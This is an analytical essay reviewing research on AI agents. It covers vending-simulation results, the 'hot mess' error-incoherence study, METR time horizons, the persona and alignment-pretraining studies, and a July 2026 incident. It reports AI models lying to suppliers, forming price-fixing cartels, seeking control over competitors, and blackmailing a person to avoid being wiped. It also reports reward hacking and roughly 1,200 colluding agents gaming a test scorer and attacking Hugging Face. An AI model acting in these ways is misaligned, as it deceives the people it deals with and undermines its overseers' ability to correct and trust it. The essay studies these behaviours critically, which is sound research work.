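Claude Fable 5 planned further ahead. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, it reasoned about selling stock to a competitor and "locking him into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain". Nobody had told it to seek power over competitors, so this is the sort of instrumental goal Bostrom's convergence thesis predicts. In Andon Labs' other business simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

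### Does dishonesty pay?

If misconduct simply resulted from skill at seeking profit, the models that earned the most should be the most ruthless. The table gives average balances for models working alone, and the conduct that Andon Labs reported in those runs and in the arena.

| Model | Average final balance | Reported conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, no price-fixing |
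| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Invented supplier offers, price-fixing in all six arena games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, no price-fixing |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers, no price-fixing |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | Quoted real prices |

The highest earner in the table never lied. Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 came out about two months apart and had the same task, but Opus 5 proposed or joined price-fixing in every arena game, while Opus 5.5 considered it about thirty times and always rejected it. Training is the most likely reason for the difference. But Opus 5.5 kept lying to suppliers, which a model with a general commitment to fair dealing would not have done. A pure profit-maximiser would have judged both lying and price-fixing by how much money they made, so Opus 5.5 fits neither description well.

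Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) is subtitled "Better Alignment, Worse Performance", because Opus 4.8 had largely stopped deceiving people and earned less than Opus 4.7. Honesty may not be why it earned less. Anthropic found Opus 4.8 somewhat less robust than Opus 4.7 in several settings where it acts as an agent, for instance against hidden instructions in the text it reads, and a shopkeeper who is easier to trick will earn less even if they lose no money by being honest. *AutoVend* (2026), a newer vending test, makes the general point that it is hard to tell much from final balances about why an agent succeeded or failed.

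General ability predicts earnings poorly when models come from different developers. In September, Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) scored Claude Fable 5.1 five points above GPT-6 Astra on a broad index of intelligence, but Fable 5.1 made $5,422 in the vending test, about a third of Astra's balance. Fable 5.1's successor, Fable 5.2, leads the index (O'Shei, *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*, 2026) but came 12th in the vending test with $9,628. These results count against the simple version of the capability explanation, though Fable might still lack some narrower skill, such as bargaining.

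Fable 5.2 also suspected that it was taking a test. 新智元 reports that the model remembered the original paper's description of how simulated customers respond to prices. It took a supplier's bankruptcy for a trap and customers' complaints for exam questions. It placed only small orders, so it did not get wholesale prices, and because it bargained poorly it paid 40 per cent more for the same goods. Andon Labs thinks that reluctance to take risks explains only part of the poor result. Still, a model that cared only about the final balance should have found it useful to know how the customers respond to prices. Its caution suggests that its choices depended on its guess about its situation as well as on the goal in its instructions.

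These comparisons suggest that training and instructions explain how models treat people, and that limited capability explains much of the early muddle over prices and stock. The evidence on instructions is weaker because the model, the customers and the wording of the instructions all changed between the office shop and the simulation. Running one model in the same shop under both sets of instructions would isolate their effect.

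Selling to real customers is still harder for language models than selling to simulated ones. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) summarises a reporter's trip to a shop that Andon Labs had handed over to AI. The shop had no customers and was losing money fast. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, models come up with their own businesses and try to make a profit from the public. One of these businesses, Same Day Funeral Programs, has made two sales and lost $503.

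## An experiment on whether models' errors are systematic or random

In Vending-Bench, the same model could run its business well one time and badly the next. In *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, the machine learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein (2023) had already conjectured that advanced AI would mostly fail in this erratic way, because more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently. He noted that people seem to be the smartest creatures on the planet, yet they often contradict themselves and sabotage their own plans. He argued that those who fear a superintelligence with the wrong goal assume it will be "supercoherent", meaning more consistent in its behaviour than any human or human institution.

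### Ranking sixty entities

Sohl-Dickstein tested the conjecture by surveying 14 acquaintances who did research in neuroscience, machine learning or both. Four of them listed machine learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and human institutions, 60 entities in all. Five people then sorted these by intelligence, and six others sorted them by coherence. The second group had to consider how well "a single fixed utility function" explained each entity's behaviour, and how far the entity avoided undermining itself. Sohl-Dickstein did not tell them his hypothesis.

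Within each category, the entities that ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence. However, the judges disagreed widely about coherence, perhaps because the question combined having a single goal with not undermining oneself. A thermostat is easier than Google to describe as pursuing one goal, but a company with many goals does not necessarily undermine itself in the way that someone who keeps making and abandoning the same resolution does. Sohl-Dickstein also suggested that clever animals may only look less coherent. We understand fewer of a crow's actions than of a sea anemone's, so more of what the crow does seems pointless to us.

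The choice of institutions may have affected the result too. People tend to think of institutions that have achieved something, which takes intelligence or coherence. A list of such institutions could show a negative link between intelligence and coherence even if institutions in general show none.

Even if the conjecture is right, a more capable but less coherent machine could still be more dangerous. Sohl-Dickstein suggests that an entity's effective ability is roughly its raw ability multiplied by the share of it that the entity applies coherently. If raw ability grows tenfold while that share falls from 80 to 40 per cent, effective ability still grows fivefold.

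### Splitting error into bias and variance

The survey measured opinions about machines. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured the machines' own errors. They did the research in an Anthropic fellowship programme in summer 2025, and Sohl-Dickstein was one of them. They gave a model the same task many times and split its error into a part that stays the same and a part that varies:

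error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = variance / error

Suppose a question has four options and A is correct. We can write the answer A as (1, 0, 0, 0) and the answer B as (0, 1, 0, 0). The Brier score measures an answer's error by subtracting it from the correct answer, position by position, then squaring the differences and adding them up. A right answer has an error of 0, and a wrong one has an error of 1² + 1² = 2.

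Suppose the correct answer is A, and a model answers A 70 per cent of the time and each of the other three options 10 per cent of the time. Its average error is 0.3 × 2 = 0.60. Its average answer is (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1). The bias² is the squared distance between this average and the correct answer, 0.3² + 3 × 0.1² = 0.12. The remaining 0.48 is the variance, the average squared distance between the model's individual answers and its average answer. Error-incoherence is therefore 0.48 / 0.60 = 0.80.

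The table gives the same calculation for other patterns of answers.

| Answers to one question with four options | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right 70% of the time, errors spread evenly | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.48 | 0.80 |
| Right 90% of the time, errors spread evenly | 0.20 | 0.013 | 0.187 | 0.93 |
| Right 90% of the time, otherwise always B | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.90 |
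| Random guesses | 1.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Always B | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0 | 0 |

For a set of questions, Hägele and colleagues divided the sum of the variances by the sum of the errors. Their main results for multiple-choice questions use a logarithmic measure of error, but the Brier score gave similar results.

They tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models, and normally collected at least 30 attempts at each question. None of these models is close to the frontier in late 2026. There were three kinds of task:

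- Multiple-choice tests: GPQA, on graduate-level science, and MMLU, on general knowledge. In the main results, the Claude and OpenAI models gave a probability for each option, so they could express doubt.
- SWE-bench, in which an agent repairs faults in real software. Unit tests, which are small automatic checks, score each repair.
- Questions about AI safety, such as whether the model would object to someone disconnecting it. Some listed options and others were open-ended. The open-ended ones have no single right answer, so Hägele and colleagues measured only how much the answers varied in content.

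They also trained small models of their own on an artificial task.

### Longer reasoning and larger models

Hägele and colleagues sorted the questions by how long a model reasoned about them on average, divided them into equal groups and calculated error-incoherence for each. Error-incoherence rose with reasoning length and, on SWE-bench, with the number of actions the agent took. In an extreme case, Sonnet 4 switched between two answers on almost every attempt at a question about being disconnected.

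More mistakes do not automatically mean higher error-incoherence. In the table, the model that is right 70 per cent of the time scores lower than the one that is right 90 per cent of the time. One reader thought the result was obvious because models make more mistakes on harder tasks, but it also depends on the kind of mistake. On easy questions, a model's few errors may come from a false belief that it repeats every time, or from mistakes in the answer key, which the calculation assumes is correct. A model that always gave the true answer to a wrongly marked question would have an error-incoherence of 0 on it.

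The results for model size were mixed. Hägele and colleagues compared Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Larger models were more accurate at every level of difficulty. Their errors also became more consistent on easy MMLU questions but more scattered on the hardest ones, though this last trend was noisy. Gemma 3 models showed much the same pattern, but Llama 3 models did not become more scattered on the hardest MMLU questions. Reasoning length predicted error-incoherence better than model size did.

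Error-incoherence on hard questions can rise just because a model improves. The table's first model would go from 0.80 to 0.93 if it simply made a third as many mistakes. Users of the larger model would see fewer wrong answers of every kind, so such a rise does not mean that the model is more erratic in a way that would trouble them.

Averaging several attempts, called ensembling, reduces variance but does not change bias. If we average four attempts by the model that is right 70 per cent of the time, variance drops from 0.48 to 0.12 and error-incoherence drops to 0.50. With 32 attempts, error-incoherence drops to 0.11. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and found that variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of attempts averaged. But an agent that has sent an email or deleted a file often cannot undo the action and average over other attempts.

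### Training a model to imitate an optimiser

The artificial task directly tested whether a model learns the right goal before learning to pursue it reliably. Hägele and colleagues wrote a program that descends in small steps to the lowest point of a four-dimensional mathematical bowl, which is much steeper in some directions than in others. They recorded 20,000 of these descents and trained small language models on them to predict the next step as a string of digits. Each model then took 2,048 steps by itself from each of 4,096 starting points.

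Larger models ended up closer to the bottom. As size increased, bias fell much faster than variance. Hägele and colleagues concluded that the models learned the correct objective faster than they learned to carry out long, coherent sequences of actions.

In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, RobertM objects that the smaller models had no rival objective. They failed because they could not follow the path, and he points out that such errors count as bias even though they don't come from having the wrong goal. I think this is right. Unlike in the other experiments, the models always took the step they rated most likely, so the variance came from different starting points. A model that began twice at the same point would have ended at the same place. The result shows that these models improved more at aiming for the bottom on average than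 at reaching it from every starting point, but not how a model that had learned a wrong goal would behave.

### Does a random error mean there is no goal?

RobertM objects more generally that the definition differs from ordinary English, in which an incoherent agent is confused or works against itself. By the study's definition, a broken model that gives the same answer to everything is perfectly coherent. Similarly, in the table, the model that guesses at random scores lower for incoherence than the one that is right 90 per cent of the time. RobertM asks why anyone should be reassured by a powerful model whose error is tiny and consists almost entirely of variance.

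Error-incoherence also differs from a lack of coherent preferences, the flaw that money pump arguments are about. Omohundro's traveller, who prefers each of three cities to the next in a circle, might drive the same circle on every trip and have an error-incoherence of 0. A chess player who wants only to win but blunders differently in every game has a high error-incoherence. Varied behaviour isn't always a mistake, though. One commenter pointed out that the best strategy in a game may be to choose at random, as in rock, paper, scissors, where a predictable player loses.

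RobertM also complains that the study ignores deceptive schemers, AIs that behave well under observation so that they can pursue another goal later. A co-author replied that a schemer's failures would count as bias, because it would consistently cause an outcome nobody intended. This is true only if the schemer acts on its goal consistently during the test. If it passes every test, it adds nothing to the measured error. If it sabotages one run in ten, always in the same way, its error-incoherence is 0.90, the same as that of the model in the third row of the table.

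The best defence of the study came from another commenter, David Johnston. Many people who fear superintelligence expect a machine's abilities to carry over to new situations better than the goals its makers intended. Such a machine would be good at pursuing the wrong goals, so its failures would usually be consistent. If the failures of very capable models are inconsistent instead, that is some evidence against this fear. Johnston still called the study "extremely weak evidence" that much more capable AI will be more prone to confusion than to scheming.

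I think Johnston's argument gives the right reason to measure error-incoherence, but these tasks could not test that argument well. A model has little reason to aim for a wrong answer to a science question, so consistent errors mostly reflect false beliefs or missing skills. Hägele and colleagues say that what developers trained the models to do on these tasks probably did not differ meaningfully from what the developers intended. They worry that where the two do differ, consistent error will dominate as models improve. For example, a model that learns in training to get full marks by altering the unit tests could do so every time. They therefore recommend more research on reward hacking.

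The paper also gives a theoretical reason to expect scattered failures. A language model is a dynamical system, in which each state leads to the next, and only a tiny fraction of possible dynamical systems steadily pursue one fixed objective. RobertM responded with text written by Claude Opus 4.5, which points out that systems that produce grammatical English are just as rare, yet training finds them. One author agreed and said the point was that developers have to work hard to get any interesting property. But AI companies do work hard to build systems that reliably solve long problems. The author's better reply was that companies try to reduce the total error, which does not determine how the remaining error divides into bias and variance.

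### Why do long attempts vary more?

Hard questions take longer, so difficulty might explain the link between long reasoning and scattered errors. To control for difficulty, Hägele and colleagues split the attempts at each question into a shorter and a longer half. Accuracy was similar in both halves, but error-incoherence was much higher in the longer half. They found the same on SWE-bench when they split attempts by the number of actions.

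A critic suggested another explanation for these data, which is that a long argument can make more answers look plausible than a short one can. On a question about an ambiguous legal contract, for example, a short argument may support only the obvious reading, while longer arguments can support three or four. The question itself would then make longer attempts vary more, whichever model answered it. The experiment cannot distinguish this explanation from a tendency of models to become less coherent as they reason for longer.

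Longer reasoning by itself probably does not cause the scatter. When Hägele and colleagues gave models a larger budget for reasoning, accuracy rose and error-incoherence fell slightly, except in Sonnet 4. Perhaps a model reasons for an unusually long time when it has already made a mistake, and a larger budget would not cause that mistake.

High variance might also have several causes that need different remedies. A different reader of the study described three kinds of failure, which we can illustrate with an agent that deletes customer records while tidying a database:

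- It lost track. Its instructions told it to keep those records, but hundreds of steps later this had stopped affecting what it did. Repeating the instruction just before the deletion should prevent the mistake.
- It did not check. A single search would have revealed that the records were in use, but the agent never looked. Prompting it to gather information before risky actions should help.
- It made a bad judgement. It knew that the records were in use and deleted them anyway, so neither remedy would work.

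The reader predicted that losing track causes most of the variance, and that it becomes more common as tasks get longer while the other two causes do not. This is plausible, and researchers could test it by applying the remedies to recorded failures. Only the agent that judged badly could resemble the rational machine of fiction, and only if it keeps making the same choice. Better memory would probably make agents that lose track more persistent, whatever their goals.

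### What the authors changed

RobertM accepted the result about length and objected mainly to how the study presented the result about size. In the abstract, Hägele and colleagues emphasised that larger models were more incoherent "in several settings". RobertM replied that in most of the experiments, coherence stayed the same or increased with size. For example, Gemma 3's error-incoherence fell with size in four of the five groups of questions. Johnston thought this claim was selective too, since several comparisons showed no clear trend, and RobertM toned it down.

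In a comment under RobertM's post, one of the authors conceded that the word "coherence" had caused a lot of confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. The author also agreed that some of the writing overstated what the results imply about superintelligence, and promised to revise the paper and the accompanying blog post. A later comment contained an apology for the blog post, which the team had put together hastily, and a defence of the paper.

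Hägele and colleagues revised the blog post. They now write "error incoherence" and describe its relationship with intelligence as "inconsistent". They originally wrote that scale "doesn't imply supercoherence", but now say only that it doesn't imply that errors will be more coherent. In a new paragraph on limitations, they explain that their method needs tasks with well-defined targets and so reveals less about open-ended or hidden goals.

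They changed the paper less. The term "error-incoherence" appears throughout the appendices, but the abstract still has "incoherence" and the same emphasis on larger models. Hägele and colleagues also still predict in the abstract that future AIs will sometimes cause industrial accidents but are less likely to pursue a misaligned goal consistently. The results on long tasks give some support to the prediction about accidents, but the prediction about misaligned goals needs evidence from tasks where a model could have such a goal.

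### METR's measurements of task length

Some readers found growing incoherence hard to reconcile with the steady rise in how much work AI agents can finish. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures this rise with the "time horizon". It pays skilled people to do software tasks, records how long they take, and has AI agents attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from the time people needed. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50 per cent time horizon as the task length, measured by how long people take, at which the curve predicts that the agent will succeed half the time.

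A time horizon of eight hours is indirect evidence of task persistence, although it does not mean that the agent works for eight hours, because agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. METR does not count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, since many people could work on them separately. A typical long task is to debug a complicated system in which each repair reveals a new problem, so the agent has to build on what it has already tried. Success at such a task requires persistence, but failure might be due to a lack of either persistence or skill.

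*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives time horizons of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), appeared on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months, or increasing roughly tenfold each year.

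The exact lengths are uncertain. The 95 per cent confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. That estimate used a set of 228 tasks, described in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). Only 31 of them took eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of those. The November update added much longer tasks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that errors in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis.

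The same proportional increase in task length is also harder to achieve at some lengths than at others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks lasting between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

The tasks also favour work that a computer can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR also had models design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. Models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An agent could work on such tasks for a long time and still do them badly.

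An agent can have a longer time horizon and also higher error-incoherence. Suppose an agent fails a task half the time, and we count a failure as an error of 1 and a success as 0. Its error is 0.5, its bias² is 0.5² = 0.25 and its variance is also 0.25, so its error-incoherence is 0.5. A better agent that fails only 5 per cent of the time has an error-incoherence of 0.95, which means its rare failures count almost entirely as random. Agents have also sustained a collective effort outside such tests, in the Hugging Face incident of July 2026.

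However, METR's results for GPT-5 show that failures on long tasks are not always random. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on the mixed tasks, its error-incoherence across all the tasks was only about 0.17. An agent that lacks the skill for a task will fail it every time, so the low figure does not suggest that GPT-5 was pursuing some other goal.

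## Do models learn from human writing how an AI behaves?

The failures that METR recorded for GPT-5 look like gaps in skill, not signs of a hidden goal. If a language model did act on a goal its developers never intended, it might have learned that goal from its training text, which includes *2001*, Asimov's robot stories and decades of forecasts about machines that seek power. Writing about the rational machine could then help produce the behavior it describes.

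### From predicting text to playing an assistant

In pretraining, the first of two main stages of training, a language model learns to predict how all kinds of text continue, from novels to computer code. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. To continue the story plausibly, a model has to keep track of what each of them wants and knows. Marks and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, use the word "personas" for the characters a model can write this way.

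In post-training, developers format text as a conversation between a user and an AI assistant. The model writes the assistant's lines, and the developers adjust it towards the lines they prefer. Marks and colleagues think this mostly selects and refines one persona out of the many the model can already write. On their account, each training example is evidence about what sort of character the assistant is. An assistant that slips security flaws into a user's program is probably not both kind and competent, and models trained on such examples have later expressed a wish to harm people. Training on the same code does not have this effect when the user's message explicitly asks for insecure code.

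The model also learns early in post-training that the assistant is an AI, which makes everything in its training data about AIs relevant. Marks and colleagues started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with words about not revealing a secret goal, and the model continued with "making paperclips". Anthropic had no reason to train for that goal, but it is a stock example in writing about AI risk. This is weak evidence about the model's actual goals, because the researchers supplied the premise of a secret goal and the model only had to complete it plausibly. The persona account also fits Claudius's promise to turn up in a blue blazer.

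### An experiment with good and bad AIs

To test whether text about AI changes how models behave, researchers have to vary that text and keep the rest of the training the same. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this with models of 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, training each on about 550 billion tokens, or fragments of words. They trained one model on ordinary web text. For another, they used a keyword filter to remove most discussion of AI and stories about evil machines such as HAL, which cut about 9 per cent of the text. They trained others on ordinary text plus synthetic documents, such as news articles, research papers and film plots, in which AIs behaved either well or badly when the stakes were high. These documents made up about 1 per cent of the training text.

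The test had 4,174 questions, each with two possible actions. In one question, the model has to design its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the model's own. The misaligned action usually offers something on Bostrom's list of instrumental goals, such as survival or resources. The test therefore measures how strongly a model predicts that an AI assistant will act like the rational machine.

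Tice and colleagues then gave the models identical post-training, first on about two million example conversations and then on pairs of better and worse answers. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action on the 2,671 questions that the synthetic documents covered. For the second column, the instructions described the model as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

| Text about AI in pretraining | Misaligned choices before post-training | After post-training |
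|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 34% |
| Most of it removed | 31% | 28% |
| Bad AIs added throughout | 51% | 21% |
| Bad AIs added only in the last 9% of training | 67% | 42% |
| Bad AIs added only at the very end | 74% | 43% |
| Good AIs added throughout | 9% | 9% |
| Good AIs added only at the very end | 1% | 9% |

Text about good AIs made a large difference, and about two thirds of it remained after post-training. Before post-training, the text also reduced misaligned choices from 40 to 6 per cent on 1,503 questions for which Tice and colleagues had written no documents. The models had therefore learned more than the answers to particular questions.

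The evidence that text about bad AIs does harm is weaker. A model that chose at random would pick the misaligned action half the time, so scores of 45 and 51 per cent are both close to chance. The models that scored 67 and 74 per cent were well above chance, but they were given text about bad AIs only late in training. After post-training, the model trained on such text throughout did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for post-training to target. Marks and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that text about malign AIs makes the finished assistant more malign, but it had that effect only when it came late in training.

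Other methods can have similar results. Olmo 2, a public model of about the same size, was trained without the added documents and made misaligned choices 8 per cent of the time under the same instructions. Tice and colleagues also tried fiction, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion, but it worked much less well than documents about high-stakes decisions.

### Blackmail and science fiction

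Anthropic had more success with stories. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Claude 4 models blackmailed people in a fictional test. In one version, the model handles a company's email and has the goal of serving American interests. It learns that a man called Kyle is about to wipe it and is having an affair. Models that blackmail Kyle often reason that they could no longer serve their goal if he wiped them, which is Bostrom's argument for survival as an instrumental goal.

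The model may have reasoned its way to this, or it may have written what an AI in a thriller would say. Kutasov and colleagues favour the second explanation and think the model treats the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story, falling back on what it learned about AIs in pretraining, most likely from science fiction. In a related test where the model could sabotage cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the AI in the scenario was not called Claude. An AI's name doesn't affect whether survival would help it reach its goal, so a model that considered only that question would have behaved the same under any name.

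Kutasov and colleagues then trained models on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, together with stories about admirable AIs. The blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories weren't about blackmail. Training on about 10,000 examples of an assistant turning down similar opportunities to misbehave reduced misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 per cent, while examples in which the assistant also discussed its ethical reasons reduced it to about 3 per cent. It is unclear why stories helped here but not in the study by Tice and colleagues, who suspect that their small models could not apply lessons from everyday stories to high-stakes choices.

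### Amodei on the single-minded machine

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026), the head of Anthropic uses the persona account to dispute the standard argument that AI will seek power. He writes that this argument assumes models are "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal". He thinks they inherit a wide range of humanlike motivations from pretraining, and that post-training mostly selects among these. Post-training can also teach a model how to carry out a task, so the model doesn't have to work out a method from the goal alone. For example, a model that has learned to keep accounts as an honest accountant does may never consider theft, even when theft would be profitable.

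Some readers accused Amodei of attacking a straw man, but one participant in *On the Adolescence of Technology*, a LessWrong discussion, rejects the accusation. Omohundro's chess robot has a single goal that governs everything it does, so Amodei did not invent the idea of such a machine. But Yudkowsky and Soares's argument requires only a machine that reliably steers towards some outcome, which a machine with many motives can do.

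Amodei still thinks AI could be dangerous. He expects models to become more coherent as they take on longer tasks, and some of their odd behaviours could then be both persistent and destructive. A model might infer from its training text that AIs rebel, or that it is in a video game that it wins by defeating everyone else. It might also have a power-hungry personality and pursue power as a final goal rather than an instrumental one, like a person who enjoys being an evil mastermind more than anything the scheme would achieve.

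### Training for task success

Developers increasingly reward models for completing tasks, and enough of this training might override a character learned from text. Programs have learned to play chess and Go better than any human through reinforcement learning alone, without seeing any human games, so their pursuit of victory can't have come from a persona. Marks and colleagues accept that much more post-training could produce goals that belong to no persona, but they did not find their account less useful in 2025, when post-training grew substantially.

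A system could even pursue a goal that none of its characters has. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that can write two characters: Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train the model to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. It might learn to write Alice as lying, or it might switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, the system deceives its users although neither Alice nor Bob lies.

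There is some direct evidence that training models with rewards for correct answers weakens the characters they play. *PerMix-RLVR* (2026) found that such training made models' accuracy depend less on the character they were playing, but could also make them play it less faithfully. One test had models solve mathematics problems in the character of a kindergartener. Answering correctly conflicts with sounding like a small child, so some loss of faithfulness is unsurprising. The study also concerned roles that a prompt assigns for one task, which may be easier to weaken than the assistant's usual character.

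Tice and colleagues did not use this kind of training. Kutasov and colleagues did continue training with reinforcement learning, and the benefits of their documents lasted. But they chose exercises that reward harmless behaviour, and they do not believe their methods would stop a model from learning to reward hack where training encourages it.

Amodei describes an experiment in which Anthropic told Claude not to cheat, then trained it on tasks where cheating was rewarded. Claude cheated, and went on to behave destructively in other ways, as if it had decided it was a "bad person". When the instructions invited it to cheat, it still learned to cheat but did not misbehave more widely. This suggests that what the model had learned about cheats from human writing affected what else it did. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), which summarises research by MacDiarmid and colleagues on the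 same problem, adds that standard safety training made the model behave well in conversation but not when it acted as an agent. Examples of good character in the training text did not protect Tice and colleagues' models from a similar problem. After further training on bad medical or financial advice, all of them gave harmful answers on unrelated subjects.

### Hacking's looping effect

If writing about AI changes AI, researchers who publish their findings may alter what they study. In *Making Up People*, a 2006 essay in the London Review of Books, the philosopher Ian Hacking describes a similar process in people, which he calls the looping effect. Experts classify people, the people change, and the classification then has to change too. For example, a few psychiatrists began to diagnose multiple personality around 1970. Patients at first had two or three personalities, but within a decade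 the average was 17, and drawing out more of them had become part of the therapy. Television talk shows spread the theory that childhood abuse was the cause, and patients retrieved memories of abuse. In *Kinds of People*, Hacking (2007) calls people who change in this way "moving targets".

AI has a comparable loop. People write that AIs scheme, models train on that writing, researchers publish what the models do, and later models train on the published results. Marks and colleagues think that information about earlier chatbots already influences the characters that newer ones play. Kutasov and colleagues deliberately tested models pretrained before Anthropic published the blackmail test, so that the models could not have read about it. Claude Fable 5.2, by contrast, had read about its vending test.

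The comparison fails where it depends on how people understand themselves. The patients Hacking described knew what their doctors called them and built lives around it. Other people have fought their classification, as gay people did when they took control of it from doctors. A model changes because developers adjust its parameters, and Tice and colleagues' models may have needed only enough self-understanding to connect the words "You are an AI" with their training text. A patient can also change between appointments, but a model's parameters normally stay fixed after training, so new writing about the model can change them only in the next round of training.

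These differences make the effect easier to test in models than in patients. Tice and colleagues trained roughly the same model with and without writing about AI, for about $35,000 per model. Nobody can bring up the same patient twice, with and without the talk shows.

### Callon's economic man

The French sociologist Michel Callon made a related claim about economics in his introduction to *The Laws of the Markets* (1998). He argued that economic man, the cold calculator of the textbooks, does exist, but only where people have built the arrangements that let him calculate. Callon was answering critics who had long called economic man a fiction, and sociologists who had tried to give him "a bit more soul", a phrase of Callon's quoted in *Economic Sociology, Homo Economicus, and Performativity of Economics* (2018). One of his examples is a strawberry market in central France. Growers there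 had dealt with buyers they knew, until an adviser trained in economics helped to set up an auction. Buyers then bid for standardised batches at prices shown on an electronic display, and behaved much more as the textbooks predict.

Claudius fits this account quite well, since its shop improved after Anthropic changed the tools and instructions as well as the model. GPT-3.5's consistency also depended on how the experimenters worded the prices. In both cases, good calculation came from a model together with a suitable setting, much as Callon's economic man is a buyer together with an auction.

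Callon's claim is sometimes overstated, as if stating an economic theory were enough to make it true. A registrar can make a couple married by declaring that they are, but developers can't make a model a rational agent just by calling it one. They have to train and equip it, and they may fail.

Callon's claim also doesn't settle whether the standard of rationality is itself social. Even if buyers learned to compare prices only because an economist set up the auction, a buyer who wants only strawberries still wastes €2 by paying €12 for a batch when an identical one costs €10. A social constructivist can reply that the auction also changed what people were buying, since the extra €2 might once have bought a grower's goodwill. That is a good reason to ask what the buyer wants before calling the choice irrational.

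The same holds for a model. Developers could make one consistent by training it only on stories about consistent machines. Its rationality would then have an entirely social origin, but a trader could still take money from a model with circular preferences, whatever its training. Hacking took a similar view of the sciences that change the people they study. He wrote that the looping effect "in no way calls into question the objectivity" of their methods.

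## The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

Callon's strawberry buyers could calculate well because an adviser had helped to build an auction for them, whereas in July 2026 AI agents at OpenAI built their own way of working together. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone on a security test, but about 1,200 of them found one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and divided up the work of cheating on the test. About 700 of them later attacked Hugging Face.

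OpenAI gave three outside researchers six days on its premises to study the agents' messages and reasoning. The researchers published their findings through METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, as *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). About 95 per cent of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release and describes as "highly-persistent". Nearly all the others ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

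The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known flaw, which the agent has to use to retrieve hidden data called a flag. Its makers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks are impossible. On the evening of 8 July, an agent that named itself PHASEONE10841 decided that its task was impossible and left a message asking other agents for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted nearly 1,200 messages.

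Within hours, the agents had a way to work out the right flag for any task. They carried on for days because they believed the scorer would also read the record of their work and fail any agent that had not used the intended flaw. They looked for ways to fool the scorer, and most of those that attacked Hugging Face were trying to learn how the scorer worked. The attack peaked on 11 July. Early the next morning, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, and Wijk and colleagues don't know why. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July. By then, the agents had not found a general way to fool the scorer.

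### Planning and division of labour

Much of this resembles the rational machine. Each agent had a limited budget, but the project continued when one agent's budget ran out. About ten hours after the first message, a new agent arrived with the same task as PHASEONE10841 and much more budget left. PHASEONE10841 gave it a file of notes, and the new agent became the main coordinator. It sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all assignments on the message board while it was active, and the agents that received them often passed parts of the work to others.

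Wijk and colleagues picked 30 agents at random and found that 9 had received work that began with this coordinator. Because the sample is so small, the true share could be from about 17 to 48 per cent. Even the lower figure would mean that one agent directed the work of about 200 others.

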